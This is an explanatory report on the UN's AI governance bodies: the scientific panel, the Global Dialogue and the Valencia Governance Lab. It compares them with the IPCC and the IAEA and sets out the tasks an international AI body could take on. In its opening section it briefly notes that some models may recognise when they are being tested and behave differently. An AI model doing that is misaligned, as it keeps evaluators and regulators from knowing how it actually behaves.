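# The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab and the design of international scientific bodies for AI: lessons from the IPCC and the IAEA

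## The institutions and the problem they address

International scientific bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) are organisations that governments set up jointly to find out what research shows about the technology or, in more ambitious proposals, to check what its developers do. Since 2023 the United Nations has created a scientific panel of 40 experts, a yearly meeting of governments, and the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, a policy workshop in Valencia. Such bodies are usually compared to two older organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, so calls for "an IPCC for AI" and "an IAEA for AI" propose very different bodies.

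### What governments cannot see

Governments are making rules for AI with little evidence. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because officials need evidence before they make large decisions, but AI develops so fast that it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

Some of the evidence also conflicts. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel's members take the contrast as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, but a labour ministry in a third country still has to guess whether the effects there will be closer to those in Denmark or America.

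Private developers, mostly in the United States and China, hold much of the evidence about AI. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of notable models. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters (the banks of specialised chips that train and run models), and China had 15%. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share.

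Better access would not be enough, because the tests also have problems. Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so the scores no longer show which of the strong models are better. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Few governments can fill these gaps themselves. Even in advanced economies, most lack the technical staff to follow developments in AI, according to the same United Nations report.

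### The two precedents

The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. According to the IPCC's own history, the Assembly asked for a review of the science, the impacts and the possible responses, along with recommendations and elements that a future climate convention might include. The IPCC now aims to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means informing government choices without recommending one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). It does no research of its own. Instead, thousands of experts synthesise existing research every five to seven years to produce scientific assessments, which are structured expert judgements of what that research shows.

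The IAEA grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the General Assembly in December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and the agency came into being on 29 July 1957. The IAEA's *History* describes a dual mission to promote and control the atom. The agency spreads civilian nuclear technology and tries to prevent its help from being put to military use. It does the latter through safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. The IAEA reported that its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

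The IAEA's safeguards work produces conclusions about individual states. For India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency concluded that the items under safeguards "remained in peaceful activities"; for some other states it could draw no conclusion. The IPCC writes about the climate and does not issue such findings about a named government's conduct.

### What the UN has built for AI

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) in October 2023. Its 39 members came from government, companies, civil society and other fields, and they finished their work within about a year. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that only seven of the UN's 193 member states belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level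 Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) summarises the seven recommendations in the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat, but not an inspectorate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, and write shorter briefs when they see a need. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), follows the IPCC in calling for policy-relevant but non-prescriptive work, and it excludes military AI. The Panel is easy to confuse with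 the separate *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), partly because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel. The nations that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, requested that report.

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy and the Panel presents its report. The first meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, with 163 countries represented, according to UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. The co-chairs write a summary afterwards, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to bind anyone.

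The AI Governance for Humanity Lab (the Lab) belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the part of the Secretariat that also coordinates the Panel's support staff. Spain backed the Lab's creation. The Lab brings experts, officials and companies together to compare how countries govern AI and to try out ways to make their rules fit together. It works on policy and, unlike the Panel, does not assess the science. It also does not carry out inspections. Its papers carry limited authority because they express the views of the experts who contribute, not necessarily those of the UN (UN ODET, *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, 2026).

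No international inspectorate for AI exists. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, before that deadline, as noted in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United States, which has most of the computing power, is not keen either. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

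The UN's AI bodies came about in this order:

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity* |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology, and with it the decision to create a panel and a dialogue |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which establishes the Panel and the Dialogue |
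| February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members |
| 28 May 2026 | ODET launches the Lab in Valencia |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel releases its Preliminary Report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Dialogue meets in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The Panel issues its first thematic brief, on AI agents |
| 3–4 May 2027 | The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York |

The UN General Assembly's records show that it adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, but it did vote on the appointment of the Panel's members, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The resolution covers the Panel and the Dialogue but does not mention the Lab, which ODET runs under its general mandate to support policy dialogue. Spain had already proposed Valencia as the Lab's home in September 2025, at the Dialogue's ceremonial launch. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports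 the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Sánchez's speech there compared the UN's role in AI with its promotion of the IAEA in 1957. The comparison is fair as an argument for acting through the UN, but it does not describe anything the UN was launching that week.

### Assessing, making rules, checking

People want an international AI body to do three jobs: assess evidence, make rules and verify compliance. Drink-driving illustrates the difference. Medical researchers assess evidence when they review studies on alcohol and reaction time and report how much worse people drive at each blood alcohol level. A parliament makes a rule when it sets a legal limit. It relies on the medical review but must also decide questions that medicine cannot, such as how much risk the public will accept. A police officer who breathalyses a driver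 is verifying compliance, checking from outside whether the driver has kept to the limit.

In climate policy, the IPCC assesses the science and governments negotiate the treaties. After the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, the General Assembly noted the findings and decided to open the negotiations in which diplomats wrote the climate convention (IPCC, *Timeline*, 2023). In the nuclear field, states wrote the central rule into the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which designates the IAEA as the body that verifies compliance (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

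For AI, the Panel has taken on global assessment, but no body does the other two jobs at that level. Some countries and the European Union have their own rules, but these differ and sometimes conflict. Several leading developers have set internal risk thresholds and held back models that exceed them. The Panel's members point out that the developers define these thresholds themselves and that no outside body verifies them.

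An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would need at least one agreed rule, even a modest one, before its staff could begin verification, because inspectors need something to measure against. Assessment can start before any rule exists, as it did for climate change. The IAEA was established in 1957, before the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, but its Statute already prohibited the use of the agency's help for any military purpose. Early inspectors could check compliance with that narrower rule.

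### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Experts can do careful work and still have no effect on what governments decide. The political scientist David Cash and his co-authors published the standard explanation in a 2003 journal article. An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), drew on research into American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. It concluded that expert information influences decisions only when several audiences find it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

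Credibility means that the audience believes the science is sound. Few ministers can check a climate model or an AI safety test, so they judge by who took part, whether the process looked like science or like bargaining between interests, and whether the organisation has been right before.

Information is relevant, or "salient" in Cash and colleagues' term, if it bears on a choice the audience faces and arrives in time to affect it. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment as a cautionary example. Its intended readers, the parties to the UN's biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen to answer and largely ignored the assessment.

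Legitimacy depends on whether the audience thinks the process was fair and took account of their values and circumstances. The IPCC had trouble with this in its early years. Its organisers had focused on peer review and vetting participants, and developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists and so little of their perspective were included.

All three depend on the audience's judgement, so the same report can pass with one government and fail with another. Doing well on two tests does not make up for failing the third. Cash and colleagues do not try to define the threshold for passing, which they think varies by issue and over time. Their framework is therefore more useful for explaining why an assessment failed than for predicting whether a new one will succeed.

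The design problem is that improving a body's performance on one test often weakens it on another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Excluding officials avoids that suspicion but makes scientists more likely to answer questions nobody asked. Wider membership makes a process fairer, but it can pull the subject away from what a given government needs to know, and critics may attribute the choice of members to politics. Sometimes a step taken to meet one test also helps with another. Still, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and he warns that institutions that lose it also lose their authority.

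AI makes two of these trade-offs worse. The first is between speed and thorough review. Slow, many-layered review has helped make IPCC reports credible, but a report on AI that took five to seven years would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. The Panel reports yearly, which makes its findings more relevant but leaves less time for checking. The second trade-off is between expertise and independence. Climate scientists work largely from public measurements, whereas much of the evidence on the most capable AI models is held by the companies that sell them. Scientists from those companies would bring the Panel knowledge it cannot easily get elsewhere, but their presence would also give others an obvious reason to doubt its conclusions. Without them, the Panel depends more heavily on whatever test results the companies decide to release.

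## What the AI Governance for Humanity Lab does

The Lab's staff study the rules people have written for AI, rather than the technology itself, which is the Panel's subject. The Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, and found that most governance was voluntary and happened inside companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The Lab's main subject is interoperability, which means getting different countries' rules to work together without making them identical. A facilitator at the first Dialogue compared it to the adapters that let travellers charge a phone from a foreign socket (United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

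### A Spanish grant and an office in Valencia

The Lab grew out of an agreement between Spain and ODET. On 13 May 2025 Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, and the head of ODET, UN under-secretary-general Amandeep Singh Gill, formalised a voluntary Spanish contribution of €3 million. In return, ODET would open a division in Valencia to research AI standards, policy and risk ratings, and to support the secretariats of UN initiatives over the next two years. La Moncloa's *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025) presents the choice of Valencia as part of the recovery from the 2024 floods and describes the contribution as the most ambitious any country had made to the UN for AI governance.

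By mid-April 2026 the Lab had a head, Ana García Robles. She is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who spent nearly a decade running the Big Data Value Association, a European partnership between companies and public bodies (La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026)). It is less clear when the staff started. A Spanish news site says the Lab has been in Valencia since March (LaRepublica.es' *Valencia alberga el Laboratorio de Gobernanza de la IA para la Humanidad* (2026)), but the article is weak evidence because it also dates the first Dialogue to September 2025. García Robles was in post by 21 April, when she met Spanish officials and the manager of the UN's information technology facility in Valencia (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN’s AI Governance Laboratory* (2026)). The Lab launched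 at that facility, in the suburb of Quart de Poblet, on 28 May.

ODET and the Spanish government have not announced a staff size or separate budget for the Lab, or published a host agreement. The €3 million does not reliably indicate the Lab's size, because Spain describes the money as support for the UN's AI initiatives in general, including the Panel and the Dialogue.

Spain and the UN also describe the Lab's job differently. La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026) calls the Lab a "global coordinating body" and says its reports will feed into General Assembly decisions. ODET's launch announcement makes neither claim. The announcement is the safer guide because no UN resolution gives the Lab authority to coordinate anyone.

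### Three areas of work and two workstreams

ODET divides the Lab's work into three areas. The first, "network mobilisation", mostly means meetings with people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, which the Lab plans to hold in Valencia, in other cities and online. The second is comparing national AI policies. The third is prototyping tools for cooperation, which could include a trial form for regulators in several countries to report AI failures.

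The Lab began with two workstreams, one on interoperability and one on how companies put governance frameworks into practice. At the launch, about 60 participants worked on them for two days in four workshops, called the Valencia Dialogues. ODET promised a paper from each in time for the Geneva meeting, which was less than six weeks away.

The company workstream looks at how companies apply AI rules in practice, which legislators rarely see. A law may require "human oversight" of an AI system, but someone in the company has to decide which employee reviews which outputs and whether that employee can stop the system. The Lab set out to examine how companies make such decisions and where they run into trouble, according to *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, an article on the policy news site Digital Watch. If many companies struggle with the same requirement, regulators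 can learn that it needs rewriting. Workshops are a reasonable way to find such problems but a poor way to measure compliance, because the companies that attend are probably more conscientious than average and are describing their own conduct.

### One product under two sets of rules

Suppose a Kenyan company makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in two countries. Country A sorts AI systems into four risk levels by purpose and puts all hiring software in the second highest. Country B has only two levels and sorts by the number of people affected, so the software is high-risk there only when a large employer buys it. When one does, each country requires ten checks and a report from a laboratory that its own regulator has approved. Seven of the checks are the same in substance, such as whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men, but the company still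 has to pay for all twenty.

The two governments could start by agreeing on shared terms and publishing a table that shows how their risk levels correspond. This would save the company some legal fees, but it would still have to run every test. A common format for test reports would reduce the paperwork. Mutual recognition, where each country's regulator accepts results from laboratories the other country has approved, would save the most. The company would then pay for thirteen checks in all, made up of the seven shared ones and the three specific to each country. Neither country would have to change its standards, and B could still refuse to let the software on the market.

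The hard part is showing that seven checks are the same. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that operates worldwide, told the Dialogue that his firm had tried to match different sets of rules using an AI model and had found it much harder than expected. One problem was that "transparency" meant different things. In the international standard he described, it means that a company can explain how its model reaches a result. Under the EU's AI Act, as he read it, the company needs evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore meet either requirement without meeting the other. Ahmed concluded that a shared vocabulary is not enough, and that someone has to compare the individual controls two or three levels down.

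Japan's experience sounds more encouraging. Its officials have been working with Southeast Asian colleagues, particularly Singapore's, to compare the G7's voluntary code for AI developers with the regional framework of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Japanese adviser Yoichi Iida reported far more common ground than gaps and attributed most of the gaps to social and cultural differences. Countries may agree more easily on principles than on the evidence a company has to produce, which would explain the contrast with Infosys. If so, a high-level comparison will make mutual recognition look closer than it is.

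Sometimes B would be right to refuse A's results. Costa Rica's co-chair of the session pointed out that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text. If A's laboratory tested the hiring software on English applications, B would learn little from the results about how the software treats applicants who write in Swahili. Mutual recognition also makes B's residents depend on A's laboratories. If A approves careless laboratories, developers will take their products to them, and B will have given up its own check, which might have caught the problem.

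Governments have made incompatible systems work together before, often through legal requirements. CEIMIA (2026), a Montreal-based centre for AI expertise, cites the European Union's INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to standardise environmental data such as maps of river basins. The EU phased in the obligation and helped states with fewer resources. The directive made it easier for countries to analyse shared environmental problems, but its technical rules proved rigid and some states applied them better than others. The Lab has a similar task but no power to impose requirements.

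### What the Lab has published

The interoperability workstream's paper was to map the fragmented rules on AI for member states and set out policy options. Chatham House describes a published report from the Lab that does this and proposes interoperable standards, such as shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. With shared incident reporting, a regulator who learns of a dangerous fault records it in a form that regulators elsewhere can use to check for the same fault in their own countries. A crisis protocol settles in advance who contacts whom, and what they do, when an AI system causes serious trouble across borders. The Lab compared existing frameworks and held expert workshops, which is a good way to generate options but cannot show which of them would work.

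On the second day of the Dialogue, Gill explained the reasoning to governments more fully. He argued that when rules differ between countries, developers can move to those with weak oversight. When a system built in one country harms someone in another, it may be unclear whose law applies or who is responsible. The cost of complying with several sets of rules falls hardest on small firms, researchers and developers from low-income countries. Governments with little expertise may have to copy a powerful country's rules, even if those rules suit them badly, or risk losing access to trade and data. All four effects are plausible, but Gill did not estimate their size.

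He then presented "pathways" for cooperation, stressing that they were not prescriptive recommendations. His example was linking regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company tests a product before wide release. In the hiring case, regulators from A and B could watch the same trial and share the evidence. This looks more achievable than mutual recognition because B's officials could see the test for themselves instead of having to trust A's laboratory. Gill did not name the white paper as his source, though the pathways closely match what ODET had said the paper would contain.

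Gill credited the Lab with evidence that governance is moving from checks on a fixed model to continuing supervision of a system that changes. The shift matters most for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. He suggested responses such as staged releases and risk lists that officials keep updating. The Panel had emphasised the same shift when it presented its report the day before. The shift makes interoperability harder, because a test certificate applies to the system that the laboratory examined. If the hiring software changes every month, B's regulator may be asked to recognise a test of a version that nobody uses any more.

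The industry report has received less attention. Chatham House discusses only one report from the Lab, and Gill attributed none of his points to companies' experience, so neither account shows what the Lab learned from companies. In late September 2026, ODET's news list still had only one item about the Lab, on its May launch, with no release for either paper and nothing on later work (UN ODET's *News and Resources*). The Lab publishes on a separate website, so its staff may still be producing papers, but the list suggests that ODET has done little to bring them to a wider audience.

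### Whether the Dialogue used the work

Governments at the Dialogue heard about the Lab from Gill, who gave the scene-setting presentation for the session on safe and trustworthy AI, where interoperability was a main theme. But Gill runs the office that runs the Lab, so his citing it is weak evidence that anyone else found it useful.

Chatham House offers somewhat better evidence. It reports that the Geneva meeting built on the Panel's and the Lab's reports when it proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives and let smaller groups of countries move ahead on shared problems. Costa Rica also proposed "minimum viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. This would consist of shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages, with mutual recognition as a later goal.

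The plan clearly overlaps with the Lab's proposals, but it is unclear whether the Lab influenced it. Costa Rica's co-chair did not mention the Lab when she presented the plan, and others had been working on the same subject. In January 2026, before the Lab's launch, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" as one result of the Dialogue. Another UN institution, UNU Macau, has published a report that compares AI safety rules in China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom (*New Policy Report on Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*).

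A lasting effect of the Lab's work would probably appear in the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as global divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation, and mentions neither the Lab nor interoperability. On this evidence, the Lab contributed to the discussion, but it is hard to identify a decision that it changed.

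### What a small lab can and cannot do

The Lab's advantage is speed. It launched a year after the Spanish grant, and its first papers were due within weeks. The IAEA took more than three and a half years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a functioning agency, and its founders had to settle a statute that dozens of governments could accept. That longer process produced an agency with inspectors, however, while the Spanish grant funded workshops and papers.

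No government has to approve the Lab's papers, so its experts can set out options that some governments dislike. They can also work with whichever countries are interested, involve companies, and drop an idea that fails in a trial. A treaty body would find all of this harder, because its members would want to negotiate the wording and would treat each experiment as a precedent. The United States opposes any drift toward global governance, but it has little reason to object to the Lab because nobody has to follow the Lab's advice.

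The same freedom limits what the Lab can achieve. Member states do not vote on its findings, so no state has committed itself to them. The experts speak for themselves, not for the UN, so a diplomat who dislikes a paper can ignore it. The Lab can draft a mutual recognition agreement for two countries, but their governments must sign it and their regulators must put it into practice.

The Lab is also less secure than the Dialogue. Chatham House notes that a new secretary-general could not abolish the Dialogue on their own, because the General Assembly created it, but might give it less priority. The General Assembly did not create the Lab, which depends on ODET's support and donors' money. The two years of work that Spain and ODET announced in May 2025 end at about the time of the second Dialogue.

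Reliance on one host also raises a question of legitimacy. Spanish officials have openly said they want something in return. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for AI, said the Lab would develop knowledge that "extends the comparative advantages offered by Spain". Spain has also championed the EU's AI Act, so other governments may wonder whether a comparison written in Valencia treats European rules as the norm. There is no evidence that it does, but a list of the workshop participants and their countries would have helped answer the question, and ODET's launch announcement does not include one. In April García Robles warned that poorer countries could get a seat in such talks without real influence, La Moncloa reported.

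Chatham House expects this kind of cooperation to work best among countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China. That is probably right, but most of the notable AI models come from those two countries. Other countries can use interoperable rules to govern how hospitals, employers and ministries use these models, and they may bargain better as a group. They will have much less say over how developers build and test the models.

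## Which tasks an international AI body could be given

Governments could ask an international AI body to warn of accidents, pay for computing power in poorer countries or run its own laboratory, as well as to assess evidence, make rules and check compliance. Published proposals draw on seven tasks in all. Some could be done with little more than meetings, but others would require a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into a company's data centre.

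### The seven tasks

Suppose a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. Scientists at an assessment body would report the evidence on this ability. Diplomats at a political forum would try to agree that the danger is real and that governments should act together. Engineers at a standards body would write a test for developers to run before release, and inspectors would check that they had run it. If someone attacked a grid anyway, an emergency centre would warn operators elsewhere. A development fund could help operators in poorer countries use the same model to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, and a joint laboratory could work on better defences.

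| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Legal power needed | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | Existing research, experts' time | A report on what the research shows | A founding decision, but no power over states or companies | IPCC |
| Building political consensus | Governments' positions, expert reports | Declarations, shared principles, a decision to negotiate | Authority to call a meeting | UN climate conferences, G20 |
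| Setting standards | Technical proposals from companies and regulators | Written specifications and tests | None if voluntary; a treaty if binding | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Verifying compliance | Declarations, records, access to sites | A finding about a named state or company | For inspections, a binding agreement with the state | IAEA |
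| Responding to emergencies | Reports of incidents | Warnings and a coordinated response | None if reports are voluntary; a treaty if compulsory | World Health Organization, for disease |
| Sharing benefits and capacity | Money, computing power, data, trainers | Access to technology, trained officials | Agreements with donors and recipients | Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria |
| Joint research | Pooled money, staff and equipment | New findings and technology | An agreement on funding and control | CERN, the European physics laboratory |

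Assessment needs the least legal power because nobody has to act on the report, but finding enough to assess is harder. In *International AI Institutions* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos collected objections to an IPCC for AI. Critics noted that international climate assessments had run for almost two decades before governments founded the IPCC, and that technology companies restrict access to their data. The lack of a similar track record for AI matters less now that the Panel and Bengio's team have both published assessments. The data problem remains because developers still decide most of what outsiders see.

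A political forum can bring governments together without binding them, but its organisers have to choose whom to invite. If every government takes part, the talks may take years and produce only a text weak enough for all of them to accept. A small club such as the G7 moves faster, but the countries outside it may reject the result. China is the awkward case for AI because some governments do not want it to take part, but an agreement without it would leave out one of the two countries that produce most of the leading models.

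Standards can be voluntary or binding. Companies may ignore an ITU standard unless national law adopts it. ICAO's council adopts aviation standards by a two-thirds majority, and member states must follow them or declare where they differ. Companies can comment on the standards but cannot vote. ICAO cannot punish a state that fails to meet them, but the United States can bar that state's flights from its airspace, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024).

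Robert Trager and colleagues want to apply the same idea to AI. Under their plan, as Maas and Villalobos describe it, an international organisation would certify countries whose regulators meet a common standard, and countries would put up trade barriers against AI from uncertified places. National regulators would do most of the monitoring, so fewer foreigners would see a company's secrets. The trade barriers would put very little pressure on uncertified countries unless the largest markets joined.

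Verification can range from mild to intrusive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, at the mild end. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering, goes further by checking whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. At the intrusive end, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. Such inspections need a state's binding consent, but FATF operates without a treaty. Countries comply partly because a bad review harms their reputation, according to the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

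Responding to AI emergencies depends on prompt reports. The Advisory Body suggested that governments voluntarily share serious AI incidents at the policy dialogue, and compared this to the World Health Organization's disease surveillance. Voluntary sharing needs no new law, but governments are least likely to report accidents that embarrass them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez has proposed a permanent secretariat that would issue "red notice" alerts about dangerous systems. Developers who thought an alert was unfair could take it to an arbitration board.

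Sharing AI's benefits is the task many poorer countries care about most. In 2024 the Advisory Body reported that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. A fund could buy access to these clusters, but Ho and colleagues warn that people also need training, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. They add that a powerful general-purpose system may be dangerous to share. For example, an operator who can use the grid model to find flaws in its own grid can also use it to attack a neighbour.

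Joint research makes sense when the equipment costs more than one country will pay. CERN, for example, has more than 20 member countries and spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Unlike CERN, a similar AI laboratory would need access to private companies' best models. It might also draw scarce safety researchers away from those companies.

### How scholars group the tasks

Ho and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and several Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees, wrote a few months before Guterres convened the Advisory Body. They divided eight functions among four possible organisations. Half of the functions concerned research and access to technology, and the other half rules and enforcement.

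| Possible organisation | What it would do | The main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Too little research exists, and politics may intrude |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Standards may lag behind the technology, and states need a reason to join |
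| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and share access to it | Dangerous capabilities may spread, and access alone may not help |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | Companies may refuse access to their models |

This division separates the scientists from the people who set and monitor standards. Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act for their states. They link other tasks more closely. For instance, states could receive access to the Collaborative's AI in return for accepting safety rules. Their list also includes control of "inputs" such as chips and data, which could make large AI projects easier to monitor. They have doubts about the Commission they propose, because a broadly representative one might fail to reach scientific agreement and less formal panels might better suit a fast-moving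 technology.

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, which closely match the seven tasks. Calls for an enforcement body, often an "IAEA for AI", were especially common. They warn that people who copy organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much diplomacy has changed since. States now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This pattern partly held at the UN, where governments later created a new panel and a new dialogue but gave neither any power over a state.

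Even assessment may be too much for one organisation, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's Martin School. Countries that mainly want AI's benefits will lose interest in a report that covers only the dangers of the most advanced systems, but a report that covers everything takes longer and gives governments more to disagree about. Peer-reviewed research is a rigorous basis for a report but leaves out what companies know about their newest systems. Officials who help to write a report are more likely to accept it, but they slow the work and may soften the findings.

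One proposed solution is to produce two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. The annual report's host could be the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

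Two reports now exist, but they do not divide the work this way. The Panel's reports are yearly and written by experts, so they look more like the annual scientists' report than the slow, government-led one. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a technical, scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risks and still fail to win the political support that the UN is good at building. They favoured some overlap between the two groups of experts, which Bengio's position in both provides, but thought that too much could slow or compromise the independent report.

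Some later proposals focus on legal power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional safety treaty, noting that many current initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog starts from China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation, compares four designs, and argues for a treaty body run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. That body would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries obtain the technology. Such a body would be closer to the IAEA than to anything the UN has set up for AI.

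### Why the Advisory Body stopped short of an agency

Guterres left room for a much bigger institution. His terms of reference said that the Advisory Body's second report might recommend the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI. The UN AI Advisory Body (2023) began with an interim report that proposed seven functions and did not settle who should perform them. The final report of September 2024 made seven recommendations, which match the functions only roughly:

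| Function in the interim report | Nearest recommendation in the final report |
|---|---|
| Assess where AI is heading and what it implies | A scientific panel |
| Make national rules interoperable and ground them in international norms | A policy dialogue |
| Develop and harmonise standards and risk management | A standards exchange |
| Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit | A capacity development network |
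| Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open models | The same network, a global fund and a data framework |
| Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | Special reports by the panel, and voluntary sharing of incidents at the dialogue |
| Secure compliance and accountability | No body with power to check or enforce |

The seventh recommendation, an AI office in the UN Secretariat, would support the others. The panel would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and special reports when new risks appeared. The dialogue would meet twice a year. Technical bodies would use the standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and look for gaps, because terms such as "fairness" and "safety" had no agreed meaning. The capacity network would train officials and give researchers access to computing power, and the fund would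 help pay for it. The data framework would set out common principles and model agreements for sharing AI training data.

The Advisory Body gave two main reasons for going no further: its consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and member states showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted something the UN could achieve within a year. A small office would cost less to run than separate support staff for each new body.

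These are largely judgements about what governments would accept in 2024, and they leave open whether the world needs an agency. The members warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge, and they named developments that could justify starting formal talks. These include the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The panel and the dialogue would monitor for these developments in the meantime. The report does not specify how strong the signs must be and leaves the decision to member states, so governments that agree a threshold matters could still disagree about whether AI has crossed it.

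An agency might eventually set safety norms, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. But the members doubted that the UN could copy an existing one. The IAEA deals with specific materials, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, whereas the members expected AI weapons to be cheap and easy to hide. ICAO can separate civilian aircraft from military ones, which is much harder to do with general-purpose software. The members also thought AI research needed a more distributed approach than CERN's. They advised deciding which functions AI governance needs before arguing over which organisation a new agency should resemble.

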